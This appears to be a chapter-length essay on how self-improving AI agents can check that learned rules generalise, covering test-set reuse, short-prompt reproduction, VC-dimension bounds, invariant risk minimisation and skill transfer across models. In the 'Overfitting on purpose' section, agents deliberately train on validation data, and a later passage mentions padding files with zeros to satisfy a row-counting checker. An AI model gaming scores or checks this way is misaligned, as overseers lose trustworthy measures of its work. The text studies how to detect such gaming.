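Machine learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years, adjusting their models after each result. According to the theory of adaptive data analysis, this can lead to severe overfitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether it had in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran a decade's worth of models on them.

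Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Each point of improvement on an old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. If recent models' scores had depended on the specific images in the old sets, those models should have lost the most accuracy. But on CIFAR-10, the best model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much simpler method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%.

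Recht and colleagues attribute most of the drop to slightly harder images. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool, the models recovered almost exactly their original ImageNet scores. So there was little sign that reuse had spoiled the benchmarks, although the models were sensitive to small differences in how people select images.

One possible explanation, given in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that competing models resemble one another, which leaves fewer distinct chances to fit the test set by luck. The paper also cites an argument by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt that researchers who check only whether they beat the previous best model learn less about the test set than researchers who study every score. Another possible explanation is that successful methods are easy to describe. A researcher may see thousands of scores, but the resulting method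 can often be described by a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network and a learning rate.

### Handing the result to a fresh agent

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this last explanation with agents that do machine-learning research. Agents suit this test better than human researchers because the experimenter can start a fresh copy with no memory of the earlier work.

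In the first experiment, an *explorer* agent made up to several hundred attempts at training a model, using the validation score from each attempt to decide what to try next. Whenever it reached a new best score, a second agent read its records and compressed the method into a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A third agent, the *reproducer*, received the prompt, the training data and some starter code. It had no validation data and could not see the explorer's code or records, so anything the explorer had learned from the validation data could reach the reproducer only through the prompt. All three agents were copies of Claude Opus, a language model made by Anthropic.

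The reproducer succeeded if its validation score came within 5% of the explorer's, in relative terms. The eight tasks and the results with 32 tokens were:

| Dataset | Task | Validation cases | Best scores reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables | Predict income from census data | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Gene-Expr | Classify synthetic gene data | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| SST-2 | Judge the sentiment of film reviews | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
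| CIFAR-10 | Classify small images | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |
| CIFAR-100 Diffusion | Train an image generator | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| ImageNet-1K | Classify images in 1,000 categories | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| HH-RLHF | Predict which answer people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| WikiText-103 | Predict text | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |

The reproducers matched 38 of the 41 successive best scores (92.7%), and they matched the same number with 64 tokens. In a closer test of one text-prediction method with about thirty non-default choices, five reproducers performed just as well when the prompt was cut to 16 tokens. At 8 tokens, the prompt omitted the batch size and two details of the network, and performance fell sharply.

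The 5% criterion is lenient on some tasks. On the film reviews, reproducers with a blank prompt averaged 91.1%, and the best model in a later experiment on the same data reached 94.3%, so a blank prompt would probably have passed. The same may be true of the census data, where the corresponding figures were 79.2% and 81.9%. The gene data are better evidence, because a blank prompt gave 61.8%, against 74.9% for the best model in the later experiment, so the short prompts must have conveyed something useful.

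The formal guarantee is also weak here. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 32-token prompts and 5,000 validation cases, the bound is about 20 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, including gibberish. It also covers only the reproducer's model, so we can only infer from the similar scores that the explorer's own model generalises.

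### One bit per trial

The second experiment limited the explorer's feedback to one bit after each attempt, indicating whether the new model had beaten the best so far. Bertran and colleagues call this a *ladder*, after an earlier mechanism by Blum and Hardt that returned rounded scores. Before the experiment started, they set limits of 50 attempts and seven improvements.

This makes it possible to count the models that the explorer could have produced. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so by the $j$-th improvement there are at most $\binom{49}{j-1}$ possible patterns of replies. Imagine writing down one pattern in advance and feeding it to the explorer without consulting the validation data. The explorer would end with one particular model. The models for all the patterns make up the set $\mathcal{M}$, and Sun and colleagues count possible histories of decisions in much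 the same way. With 5,000 validation cases and the 5% error allowance divided equally among seven improvements, the bound is

$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\left(2\binom{49}{j-1}\cdot 7/0.05\right)}{10{,}000}}.$$

This gives 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh, when there are about 14 million possible patterns. For the five classification tasks, a sharper inequality and, in most cases, larger validation sets reduced the widths to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The gaps between validation scores and scores on separate data were at most 1.9 points and fell within the bounds in all five cases.

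On all eight tasks, the explorer performed as well as or slightly better on the separate data with this restriction than it did with exact scores. Apparently the agent was mostly choosing between methods that differed enough for a yes or no to be sufficient.

One-bit replies do not prevent overfitting by themselves. The agent that combined 106 random answer sheets also received only one bit for each. Those replies could form $2^{106}$ different patterns, and with 100 questions the bound is 62 points, well above that agent's false gain. The ladder's guarantee depends on having both few improvements and many validation cases.

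### Overfitting on purpose

If short prompts transmit only real methods, a gain that depends on particular validation cases should disappear on reproduction. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. For some tasks they also added wrong labels to the validation set or made it much smaller, cutting the CIFAR-10 set from 5,000 images to 200. Many explorers responded by training on the validation examples.

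For 38 of 102 successive best scores, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match any of these 38 scores, a sensitivity of 100%. They also failed to match six of the other 64, a specificity of 91%.

This is a clear success against crude cheating, but such cheating is easy to catch. A model trained on the validation examples loses its advantage when someone repeats the method without them, however long the prompt is. The thresholds also make it easier to catch, because if a reproducer does about as well as the explorer does on separate data, a validation gap above 10% will almost automatically exceed the 5% allowed for reproduction. An agent that gained two points by choosing lucky settings would fall below both thresholds.

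A self-improving agent could test a skill in the same way, by giving a fresh copy of itself a short summary of the skill and checking whether performance still improves. This should expose skills that work because they contain answers to past tasks. It would not expose the rule about "final" in file names, which is already short and would work just as well for a fresh copy on the same files.

### The capacity of everything within reach

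The counting bound requires a set of rules fixed in advance. A self-improving agent can violate this requirement by adding tools, memory or new kinds of rule, each of which enlarges the set. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines when such an agent keeps its ability to learn reliably from data.

They measure the size of a class of predictors by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Unlike a count, this also works for infinite classes. They call a class *learnable* if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough to come that close to the best predictor in the class, whatever distribution the examples come from. They then collect every predictor in every class that the agent could reach through the changes its own acceptance rule allows. If $\mathcal{G}$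 is this whole collection, their theorem is

$$\mathcal{G} \text{ is learnable} \iff \mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{G}) \le K \text{ for some finite } K.$$

If $\mathcal{G}$ has a finite VC dimension, then with enough examples, measured and true errors are close for every predictor in $\mathcal{G}$ at once. If the dimension is infinite, then however many examples the learner has, $\mathcal{G}$ can fit arbitrary labels on some larger set of cases, so the learner will fail on some distribution.

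Suppose an agent classifies numbers between −1 and 1 by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree $d$ changes sign at most $d$ times, so the class of polynomials of degree at most $d$ has VC dimension $d+1$. For example, a straight line, which has degree at most 1, can label two points in any way but cannot label three points plus, minus, plus. Each time the agent raises the degree by one, it can fit its past data at least as well as before. By degree 99, it can fit any labels on 100 points, even random ones. A cap on the degree keeps the agent within the region that the theorem shows to be safe. If the agent instead keeps raising the degree because each increase looks like an improvement, no number of examples is enough to guarantee that its rule generalises. Changing only the method that finds the coefficients does not cause this problem, because the class stays the same.

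Capping the capacity of each version of the agent separately is not enough, because the rulebooks it could adopt over its lifetime may together fit any record. Suppose the agent follows one fixed rulebook at a time. Its class then contains a single predictor at every moment. Such a class has VC dimension zero, because it can label each case in only one way, so every version meets the cap.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin therefore propose a *two-gate* rule. Before looking at the validation data, the designer fixes a family of predictors whose capacity is at most $K(m)$, a limit that depends on the number $m$ of training examples. The initial agent must belong to this family. Let $\varepsilon$ be a bound on the gap between measured and true error for the whole family, and let $\tau$ be the smallest improvement worth having. The agent accepts a change only if

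- the measured validation error falls by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$, and
- the new class of predictors lies inside the fixed family.

As long as the bound holds, each accepted change reduces the true error by at least $\tau$:

$$R_{\text{new}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{new}} + \varepsilon \le \hat{R}_{\text{old}} - \varepsilon - \tau \le R_{\text{old}} - \tau.$$

The agent can reuse the same validation set in any number of rounds, because $\varepsilon$ already covers everything it might try. The number of changes it can accept is also limited. If its error starts at 30%, the best predictor in the family has an error of 10%, and $\tau$ is two points, it can accept at most ten changes.

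The drawback is a very high threshold. For the ten-word rules above, with 5,000 validation cases, $\varepsilon$ is 8.5 points, so a change would have to lower the measured error by more than 17 points, and few changes to a working agent do.

The guarantee assumes that training and validation cases are *i.i.d.*, meaning drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Real agents often violate this assumption because their actions affect which cases they meet next. The guarantee also requires that the agent cannot weaken the gates.

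Most deployed agents meet the theorem's condition that capacity be finite. For example, an agent with a fixed model and at most a thousand tokens of stored instructions has a finite number of possible rulebooks. For the theorem's guarantee to be useful in practice, capacity must also be small compared with the available data, and for an agent that can write programs it usually isn't. Without that guarantee, which covers every distribution, an agent may still do well on the one it faces. Wang, Dorchen and Jin point out that large neural networks often generalise far better than worst-case bounds would predict. Nobody has a good way to calculate the capacity of an agent that changes its tools, memory and planning together, and Wang, Dorchen and Jin leave this as an open problem.

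### Short in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) gives the standard result that limits this dependence: for any two languages that can express every computation, the shortest descriptions of the same thing differ in length by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. The constant hardly matters for a very long description, but if the translator takes 1,000 bits and the agent's rules take 50, changing the language can reverse the rules' order by length.

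Goodman's problem therefore returns, because the grue-like rule can be the shorter one in a language that has "grue" as a basic word. The counting bound still holds for any language fixed in advance. If all the test cases come from before the critical date, both rules' measured scores will be accurate for cases from that period, but the bound doesn't cover later cases.

The condition that the language comes first is easy to break by accident. Suppose an agent writes a page of notes about its past tasks, saves them as "procedure 7", and then adopts the rule "follow procedure 7". The rule is three words long only because the agent added the notes to the language, so the rule's length should include the page of notes.

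The reader's background knowledge is also part of the language in which a description is written. A 16-token prompt can specify a whole training method because the reproducer already knows the names of optimisers and network components. This is harmless if that knowledge is independent of the validation cases. But if the language model saw those cases during its original training, a few words might let it recall them. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge this and note that performance fell when prompts became very short, which should not happen if the model could recall the answers unaided. That rules out complete recall, though a partial memory of the test data could still have helped. Testing on data collected after the model was trained would be a better check.

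A more ordinary difficulty is that adding an exception makes a rule longer. "Always create a summary file" has five words, and "create a summary file when one is required" has eight. If an agent with a vocabulary of 1,000 words weighted its rules by length, as in the prefix-free version of the bound, it would favour the unconditional rule by a billion to one. In the earlier example, each failure on a task that needed no summary divided the odds in favour of that rule by seven, so the agent would need eleven such failures to overcome its preference for the shorter rule.

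Compression can also make a sound rule too broad. Suppose an agent shortens a skill one phrase at a time and stops when its test score drops. If every test task requires a summary, the agent can shorten "write a summary when one is required" to "write a summary" without lowering its score. In general, it will delete the conditions that its test cases never test, and those conditions may be what keep the rule from being applied to boundary cases.

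### The weakest rule instead of the shortest

Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, proposes comparing hypotheses by their *weakness* instead of their length. The weakness of a hypothesis is the number of statements in a given finite language that are compatible with it, so a weak hypothesis rules out little. In one of his examples, two hypotheses fit the same data. One has a single symbol and is compatible with two of six possible outcomes, and the other has two symbols and is compatible with four. Bennett's criterion selects the second because it is weaker, even though the first is shorter.

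This criterion gives a sensible answer for the summary files, if we read the conditional rule as leaving the agent free to write the file or not when no summary is required. The unconditional rule requires the file on every task. The conditional rule is longer but weaker, and it doesn't commit the agent in cases where the agent has no evidence.

Bennett also offers a proof. Let $Z_h$ be the set of decisions that hypothesis $h$ permits, and let $\bar{Z}$ be the set of decisions that can arise only outside the known task. If all tasks are equally probable, he argues, a hypothesis that fits the known task also fits a larger task containing it with probability

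$$\frac{2^{|\bar{Z} \cap Z_h|}}{2^{|\bar{Z}|}},$$

which is highest for the weakest hypothesis.

The proof seems to count a hypothesis as successful if it permits every correct decision, even if it also permits incorrect ones. In a new situation with two possible decisions, $a$ and $b$, the correct decisions could be neither, only $a$, only $b$, or both. A hypothesis that permits both includes every correct decision in all four cases, while one that permits only $a$ does so in two. The formula measures this advantage. But Bennett's definition requires a successful hypothesis to permit exactly the correct decisions, and by that standard each hypothesis succeeds in one of the four cases.

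The agent also gains nothing when it has to act. It is right in two of the four cases if it follows the stricter hypothesis and chooses $a$, and half the time on average if it follows the weaker one and picks at random. We would expect this from the no-free-lunch theorem, because its proof assumes that all tasks are equally probable.

Bennett's experiments are more persuasive than the proof, because binary arithmetic is not a random task. His program saw some of the sixteen lines of a table for binary addition or multiplication and had to fill in a missing digit on every line. It chose either the weakest or the shortest logical formula that fitted the lines it had seen. These are the percentages of trials in which it completed the whole table correctly:

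| Lines seen | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

The weakest formula did better throughout, and by a wide margin with fourteen lines. The often-quoted fivefold advantage compares 5% with 1%. Both operations used the same logical language, which has no symbol for addition. In a language with a plus sign, the correct rule for addition would be very short, so a preference for brevity might have found it quickly.

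Bennett (2024) points out in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* that if a language had a separate symbol for every possible set of states, every rule could be one symbol long, and a rule's length would be no evidence of its generality. He suggests that short rules tend to generalise in practice because useful vocabularies are limited and goal-directed processes such as natural selection favour short forms for widely applicable constraints. On this account, brevity and generality go together because of how the language developed, not because brevity makes a rule generalise. If this is true of human languages, as it may well be, the brevity of an English instruction is some evidence of its generality. Brevity is weaker evidence when it comes from abbreviations that an agent invented recently.

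Weakness also has a drawback, because the weakest rule that fits a record may only repeat what worked on the recorded cases and permit any action on others. Such a rule never forbids the right action on a new case, but it doesn't help the agent find it. The agent could trust "final" only in the careful employee's department, which would avoid mistakes in other departments but also give up any gain there.

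## Testing a rule under changed conditions

An agent that trusts "final" only in the careful employee's department loses any benefit the rule could have elsewhere. It can test the rule in other departments to find out what that benefit is. Cases from another department change the employee, naming habits and software as well as the documents, while new cases from the same department change only the documents.

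Testing a rule on fresh cases from the original department is enough to show whether it fit the earlier cases by chance. But these cases won't reveal that a rule relies on a proxy if the proxy never fails in that department, or that a rule is too broad if no boundary cases arise there. Testing under changed conditions can reveal both faults, but it can reveal that a rule is fitted to the scorer only if the scorer changes too.

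Shuffling data before splitting it into training and test sets, a common practice in machine learning, makes these faults harder to see. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The digits came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. Shuffling brings training and test scores closer together, but it also destroys the information about which features stay the same from one writer to the next. An agent can avoid this loss by recording details of each case's origin, such as the client, the date and the software version.

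### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this information into a statistical method. Suppose an agent wants to know what determines the run time $Y$ of its data jobs. It has two possible predictors, the amount of data $X_1$ and the length of the log file $X_2$. Unknown to the agent, more data makes a job run longer, and a longer job writes a longer log. In suitable units, and measured from their averages,

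$$Y = X_1 + \varepsilon, \qquad X_2 = Y + \eta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent noise with variance 1. The agent has records from two clients. The variance of $X_1$ is 1 for client A and 4 for client B, whose jobs differ more in size.

The method has three steps:

1. List every subset of the predictors, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, test whether the outcome relates to those predictors in the same way in every environment. The coefficients must be equal, and so must the distribution of the remaining errors.
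3. Keep only the predictors that appear in every subset that passed.

With enough data, the agent would find the following:

| Predictors | Client A | Client B | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of $Y$ is 2 | Variance of $Y$ is 5 | No |
| Data | $Y \approx X_1$ | $Y \approx X_1$ | Yes |
| Log | $Y \approx 0.67X_2$ | $Y \approx 0.83X_2$ | No |
| Data and log | $Y \approx 0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ | $Y \approx 0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ | Yes |

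Only the amount of data appears in both subsets that passed, so the method returns that predictor alone. This is correct, because the log is an effect of the run time.

The last row shows why the third step is necessary. For both clients, the two predictors together are more accurate than the amount of data alone, and their relation to the outcome is stable. That relation is stable only because both clients' software writes logs in the same way. If a third client's software wrote twice as much per minute, only the formula based on the amount of data would still work.

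Let $S^*$ be a set of predictors that really does have the same relation to the outcome in every environment, such as the outcome's direct causes. Let $\hat{S}$ be the set that the method returns. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, then

$$P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

If $S^*$ passes its test, the third step removes everything outside $S^*$. Since $S^*$ fails its test with probability at most $\alpha$, the probability that the method keeps anything outside $S^*$ is also at most $\alpha$. This guarantee depends only on the test of $S^*$, so the method can test thousands of subsets without correcting for their number.

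The basic version of the guarantee assumes a linear relation and noise that is independent of the causes and has the same distribution in every environment. If one client's server added more random delay than the other's, for example, even the correct subset would fail the test, and possibly no subset would pass. The guarantee also assumes that no environment acts directly on the outcome and that no hidden variable influences both the outcome and its causes, although Peters and colleagues describe an extension that allows some hidden variables. The agent doesn't need to know what changed between environments.

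With only one environment, the method finds no causes. There is no other environment to compare, so every set of predictors passes the test, including the empty set, and the intersection is therefore empty. Adding environments can only increase the number of causes that the method could find. For linear models with normally distributed noise, Peters and colleagues prove that the method can find every direct cause if, for each variable other than the outcome, some environment fixes that variable alone at an unusual value. A single extra environment can also be enough if it disturbs all these variables at once by random amounts.

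An agent may also create environments by dividing its own record. Peters and colleagues allow a division by anything that the outcome does not affect, such as a fact settled before the job began. Dividing the jobs into fast and slow ones would distort the relation between data and run time, even though that relation is causal. An agent should therefore group its past tasks by client or date, not by how well they went.

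When data are scarce, this method tends to identify too few predictors. The tests can't detect differences, so most subsets pass, and few or no predictors appear in every passing subset. An agent has the opposite problem if it tests one rule in three departments and accepts it because it found no significant difference. The fewer cases it runs, the more easily the rule passes.

The agent should instead require evidence of a gain in each department separately. If every department must pass its own test at the 5% level, the chance of wrongly accepting a rule that brings no gain in one of them is at most 5%, because that department's test would have to give a false positive. However, good rules will often fail this requirement. If a rule works in all five departments and each test independently has an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the rule passes all five tests only about 33% of the time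 ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$).

### The coloured digits

Listing subsets of predictors makes sense when the predictors are quantities such as file size. An image consists of thousands of pixels, and no single pixel causes anything of interest. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore designed invariant risk minimisation, in which the system learns its own features. A function $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. Let $R^e$ be the average loss in environment $e$. The method looks for

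$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R^e(\,\cdot \circ \Phi) \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

The condition requires the same classifier to be the best one in every training environment, given the features.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on digits from MNIST that they coloured red or green. They labelled each image by whether its digit was 0 to 4 or 5 to 9, then switched 25% of the labels at random. The shape therefore predicts the label 75% of the time in every environment. They chose the colours so that colour predicts the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

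Colour looks like the better feature in any test on new images from the training environments. If the environments are equally large, a rule based on colour is right 85% of the time and a rule based on shape 75%. Colour also beats guessing by 30 points in the first environment and 40 in the second. It therefore meets this section's requirement of a gain in each environment separately, but it still failed badly in the next environment.

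The only warning sign is that the strength of the relation varies. A classifier that uses colour should be 80% confident in the first environment and 90% confident in the second, so no single classifier is the best in both. A classifier that uses shape should be 75% confident in each. The practical version of the method adds a penalty whenever rescaling the classifier's output would reduce the loss in some environment, and this penalises colour but not shape. These were the results:

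| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The method avoided most of the failure without any instruction to ignore colour. But if colour had predicted the label 85% of the time in both training environments, the data could not have distinguished stable features from unstable ones. A rule can also be useful even if it works better under some conditions than others. Retrying a failed download works more often on some networks than on others, and an agent that dropped the rule for this reason would lose a real benefit.

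A preference for simple rules can make the problem worse. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that misleading features are often easier to detect than the real ones, so a system with limited capacity tends to rely on them. For example, most photographs of cows show grass, and a large green area is easier to recognise than the shape of a cow.

### How many environments the method needs

The coloured digits have one misleading feature and two training environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out what happens when there are more misleading features. In their model, some features relate to the label in the same way everywhere and $d_e$ others relate to it differently in each environment. They assume unlimited data from $E$ training environments. If the inputs are a linear mixture of the features, the method finds the best invariant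 predictor when

$$E > d_e,$$

and otherwise it relies on features that vary. When $E \le d_e$, there is even a predictor that uses only the varying features and has a lower training loss than the best invariant one.

For example, suppose the images have a colour and a border that are equally noisy. Colour predicts the label with strength 3 in the first environment and 1 in the second, while the border predicts it with strength 1 in the first and 3 in the second. Neither is stable, but their sum has strength 4 in both, so it looks invariant. In a third environment where each has strength 1, the sum has strength 2, and no other combination has the same strength in all three. Three environments are therefore enough to expose two misleading features, but an image or a long task description may have hundreds of them.

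The result is worse when the mixture isn't linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some predictors nearly satisfy the method's conditions and behave almost exactly like the ideal predictor in the training environments, but behave like one produced by ordinary training once the test environment is different enough. If the misleading features reverse, as colour did, the accuracy of such a predictor falls almost to zero. The proof doesn't show that the method will always find such a predictor, but it does mean that satisfying the method's conditions offers little protection unless the training environments roughly cover the range of conditions to come.

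Variations on the coloured digits also gave less encouraging results. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a version in which colour is the stable feature and shape the unstable one. The abstract problem is the same, but the practical method failed more clearly, so part of the original success probably depended on how the network handled shape and colour. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), the method did no better than ordinary training on another set of coloured digits, which was divided into environments in two different ways.

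Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped develop invariant risk minimisation, made a broader comparison in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven collections of images. Each collection had several *domains*, such as photographs and sketches of the same objects, and they tested each network on a domain it had not trained on. When they tuned every method with equal care, ordinary training did at least as well as the specialised methods. On four of the collections, its average accuracy was 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points above the best published results, though part of that margin may come from using a larger network than most earlier work.

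Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also draw attention to how researchers choose settings, such as the size of the penalty in invariant risk minimisation. A researcher who picks the settings that score best on held-out images from all the training domains assumes that the new domain will resemble the old ones. On the coloured digits, this would again favour models that rely on colour. A researcher who instead leaves out one training domain at a time, and picks the settings that do best on the missing one, assumes that old and new domains come from a common population. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until it includes a way to choose its settings, because that choice also depends on an assumption about the future.

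### Frozen skills in other models

Those results date from 2015 to 2021, and most concern image classifiers. In 2026, studies of self-improving agents used a simpler test. Researchers froze an agent's rules and tried them with another language model or on another benchmark.

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did both in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*. Their agent attempted the same 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of difficult command-line tasks, in each of five rounds, and wrote new skills after each round. One version of the agent kept every skill, while in the other a skill had to pass a format check, a comparison of runs with and without it on 14 separate tasks, and a review by a language model. The system then added the surviving skills one at a time and kept each only if the whole collection did better with it.

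The agent that kept everything improved from 48% to 62% in three rounds, then fell to 50% as its collection grew to 179 skills. The selective agent reached 72% with 37 skills. An agent with only three general skills written by people solved 46%.

The researchers then froze the 37 skills and tried them on 25 new tasks, first with Hy3, the model that had written them, and then with four others:

| Model | Gain in points | With the 37 frozen skills | With three general skills |
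|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 12 | 44% | 32% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16 | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 56% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 56% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8 | 40% | 32% |

Hy3 gained 26 points on the tasks that had supplied the skills and 12 on the new ones. The other four models gained an average of 11 points on the same new tasks. Changing the tasks therefore cut the gain by more than half, and changing the model barely reduced it further.

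These figures are rough, because each task is worth four points and the smallest gains amount to two tasks. All five models attempted the same 25 tasks, so if those tasks happened to suit the skills, every gain in the table is too high. Shang and colleagues did not report how the unselected skills performed with other models, so it is unclear whether the selection made the skills more portable.

The second transfer test used 200 short tasks from InterCode NL2Bash, where the agent turns an instruction into a single shell command. The agent solved 57.5% with the three general skills, 69.0% with the 37 selected skills and 65.5% with all 179 unselected ones. The seven-task gap between the two larger collections could be luck.

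On the long tasks that had produced them, the unselected skills left the agent only four points above its score with the three general skills, but on the short tasks they helped by eight points. Shang and colleagues suggest that a short task uses few skills, so bad ones are less likely to do damage. Someone who tested the collection only on short tasks would have missed the problem.

### Other rules as part of the conditions

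The conditions a rule operates under also include the agent's other stored rules. When Shang and colleagues dropped the last selection step and kept every skill that had passed on its own, the collection grew from 37 to 58 skills and the score fell from 72% to 64%. Skills that seemed harmless individually apparently interfered with one another, so a rule that passed its test when the agent had five others may need retesting when it has fifty.

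Earlier rules also influence how the agent writes later ones. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in Git, a tool that tracks versions of code, led to two more skills for related operations. Removing the original left those two in place, and the agent still failed four of the seven Git tasks. Removing all eight skills that the researchers had identified as harmful raised the score only from 50% to 52%. Even removing every skill they had influenced would have recovered only about half of the loss.

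Shang and colleagues conclude that an agent must test skills before adopting them, because it cannot fully undo the damage later. The precaution is sensible, but the evidence comes from one sequence of five rounds on 50 tasks, with uncertainty ranges about 30 points wide. Shang and colleagues consider the difference between a rise and a fall over five rounds too clear to be chance. Repeating the whole process several times would test this better.

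### What a change of model leaves fixed

*OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between models more directly. For each task, the system searches documentation and other public sources, writes up to four skills, and revises them against tests that it also writes. On SkillsBench, a benchmark covering eleven fields of work, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 25.5% of tasks without skills and 43.6% with them. Yan and colleagues then gave the same skill files to four weaker models. The skills helped all four, as did skills from a rival system, Memento. Skills from a third system, AutoSkill, made the weaker models perform worse than they did without skills.

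AutoSkill's skills did not help the model that wrote them, which scored 24.7% with them and 25.5% without. Yan and colleagues infer that the skills were tied to that model, but there was no gain to lose in transferring them to another, and the skills may simply have been poor.

A larger limitation is that the weaker models used each skill only on the task the system wrote it for. A skill that recorded the right column names for one spreadsheet would pass this test with any model that could follow it. The result shows that other models can follow the instructions, but it provides no evidence that the instructions would help with another task.

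Giving a rule to a different model changes what its reader already knows, how the reader understands the wording, and which mistakes it makes without help. This can expose an abbreviation that only the original model understands, or a reminder that only that model needs. Yan and colleagues also had models write skills for their own use, and found that the benefit of a method depended heavily on the model. Memento raised Opus 4.6's score by 4.6 points but lowered GPT 5.2's by 9.4. Asking the model to reason step by step about what skills it needed had the opposite effect, lowering Opus's score by 1.6 points and raising GPT's by 8.3.

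Changing only the model leaves the tasks, tools, data and scorer the same. Any competent model given the rule "trust documents with 'final' in their names" will do well on the careful employee's files and badly on another department's. Any model can also fill a file with zeros to satisfy a checker that only counts rows. Language models learned from much of the same text, so they probably share some mistaken beliefs, and agreement among five of them is weaker evidence than five independent checks.

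Changing the benchmark usually varies more conditions, but which ones change depends on the benchmark. The short shell tasks differed from the long ones in length and format but used the same commands, so testing on both would not have revealed whether a skill relied on a feature of that shell.

### The environment nobody tried

An agent can test a rule in only finitely many environments, and for any finite set of environments there is a rule that works in all of them and fails in the next. This is the sceptic's argument applied to environments instead of cases. Testing more cases in each environment doesn't solve the problem. A thousand documents from each of three departments give a precise estimate of how well a rule works in those departments, but little evidence of how well it would work in a fourth.

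The agent can draw a stronger conclusion if it assumes that the tested environments are a random sample of those it will meet. As with boundary cases, a rule that fails in a fraction $q$ of the environments the agent will meet passes in all $n$ tested environments with probability $(1-q)^n$, provided that each test gives the right answer. With five environments, this probability is about 5% when $q$ is 45%, so five passes rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 45%. Ten passes without a failure lower that limit to 26%, and 59 lower it to 5%.

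Few agents have access to 59 departments, and those they can reach are seldom a random sample. The five models in the study by Shang and colleagues, for example, were all well known, and one of them had written the skills.

### Choosing environments by expected use

In theory, the set of environments can be enormous. Arjovsky and colleagues allow it to include hypothetical ones, such as a world where someone has switched off the Sun. An agent that edits spreadsheets can ignore that world because it will never work there. It aims to keep rules that still help under the changes it is likely to meet, and the people who run it often know many of those changes.

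Suppose the operators of an accounts agent expect to replace its language model within months and to take on two clients from another country during the year. They may also change their spreadsheet software, which is less likely but would affect every file. These changes are a reason to test the agent's rules with several other models, on files with foreign dates and currencies, and in the other software, but not on medical images, however different those are from spreadsheets. If someone objects that the tests left out a change, the operators can reply that it is unlikely or would do little harm, and that reply can be checked against evidence.

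The expected use of a rule also affects how best to divide a limited number of test runs. With 120 runs, the agent could test a rule on 120 files from one client or on 40 from each of three. Testing one client gives a more precise estimate of the gain for that client, while testing three can reveal a client the rule seriously harms. If the agent will work for all three, testing all three is usually better. Where conditions vary along a scale, such as the number of rows in a file, it makes sense to test both ends of the expected range, given what Rosenfeld and colleagues found about tests far from the training environments.

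The agent should choose the environments before it sees the results. Otherwise it can too easily dismiss a department where its rule failed as irrelevant. Narrowing the rule afterwards carries a similar risk. A useless rule will score higher in about half of ten departments by luck, and if the agent limits the rule to those departments, it will seem to work wherever it applies. The agent should therefore test the narrower rule on new cases from the departments it still covers.

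Operators can't test rules against some of the changes they expect, such as a move to a model that doesn't exist yet. Testing on several current models is only a partial substitute. The agent can at least record which models, clients and software versions each rule was tested with, so that it can find the rules to retest when one of these changes.

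## Interventions and counterfactual comparisons

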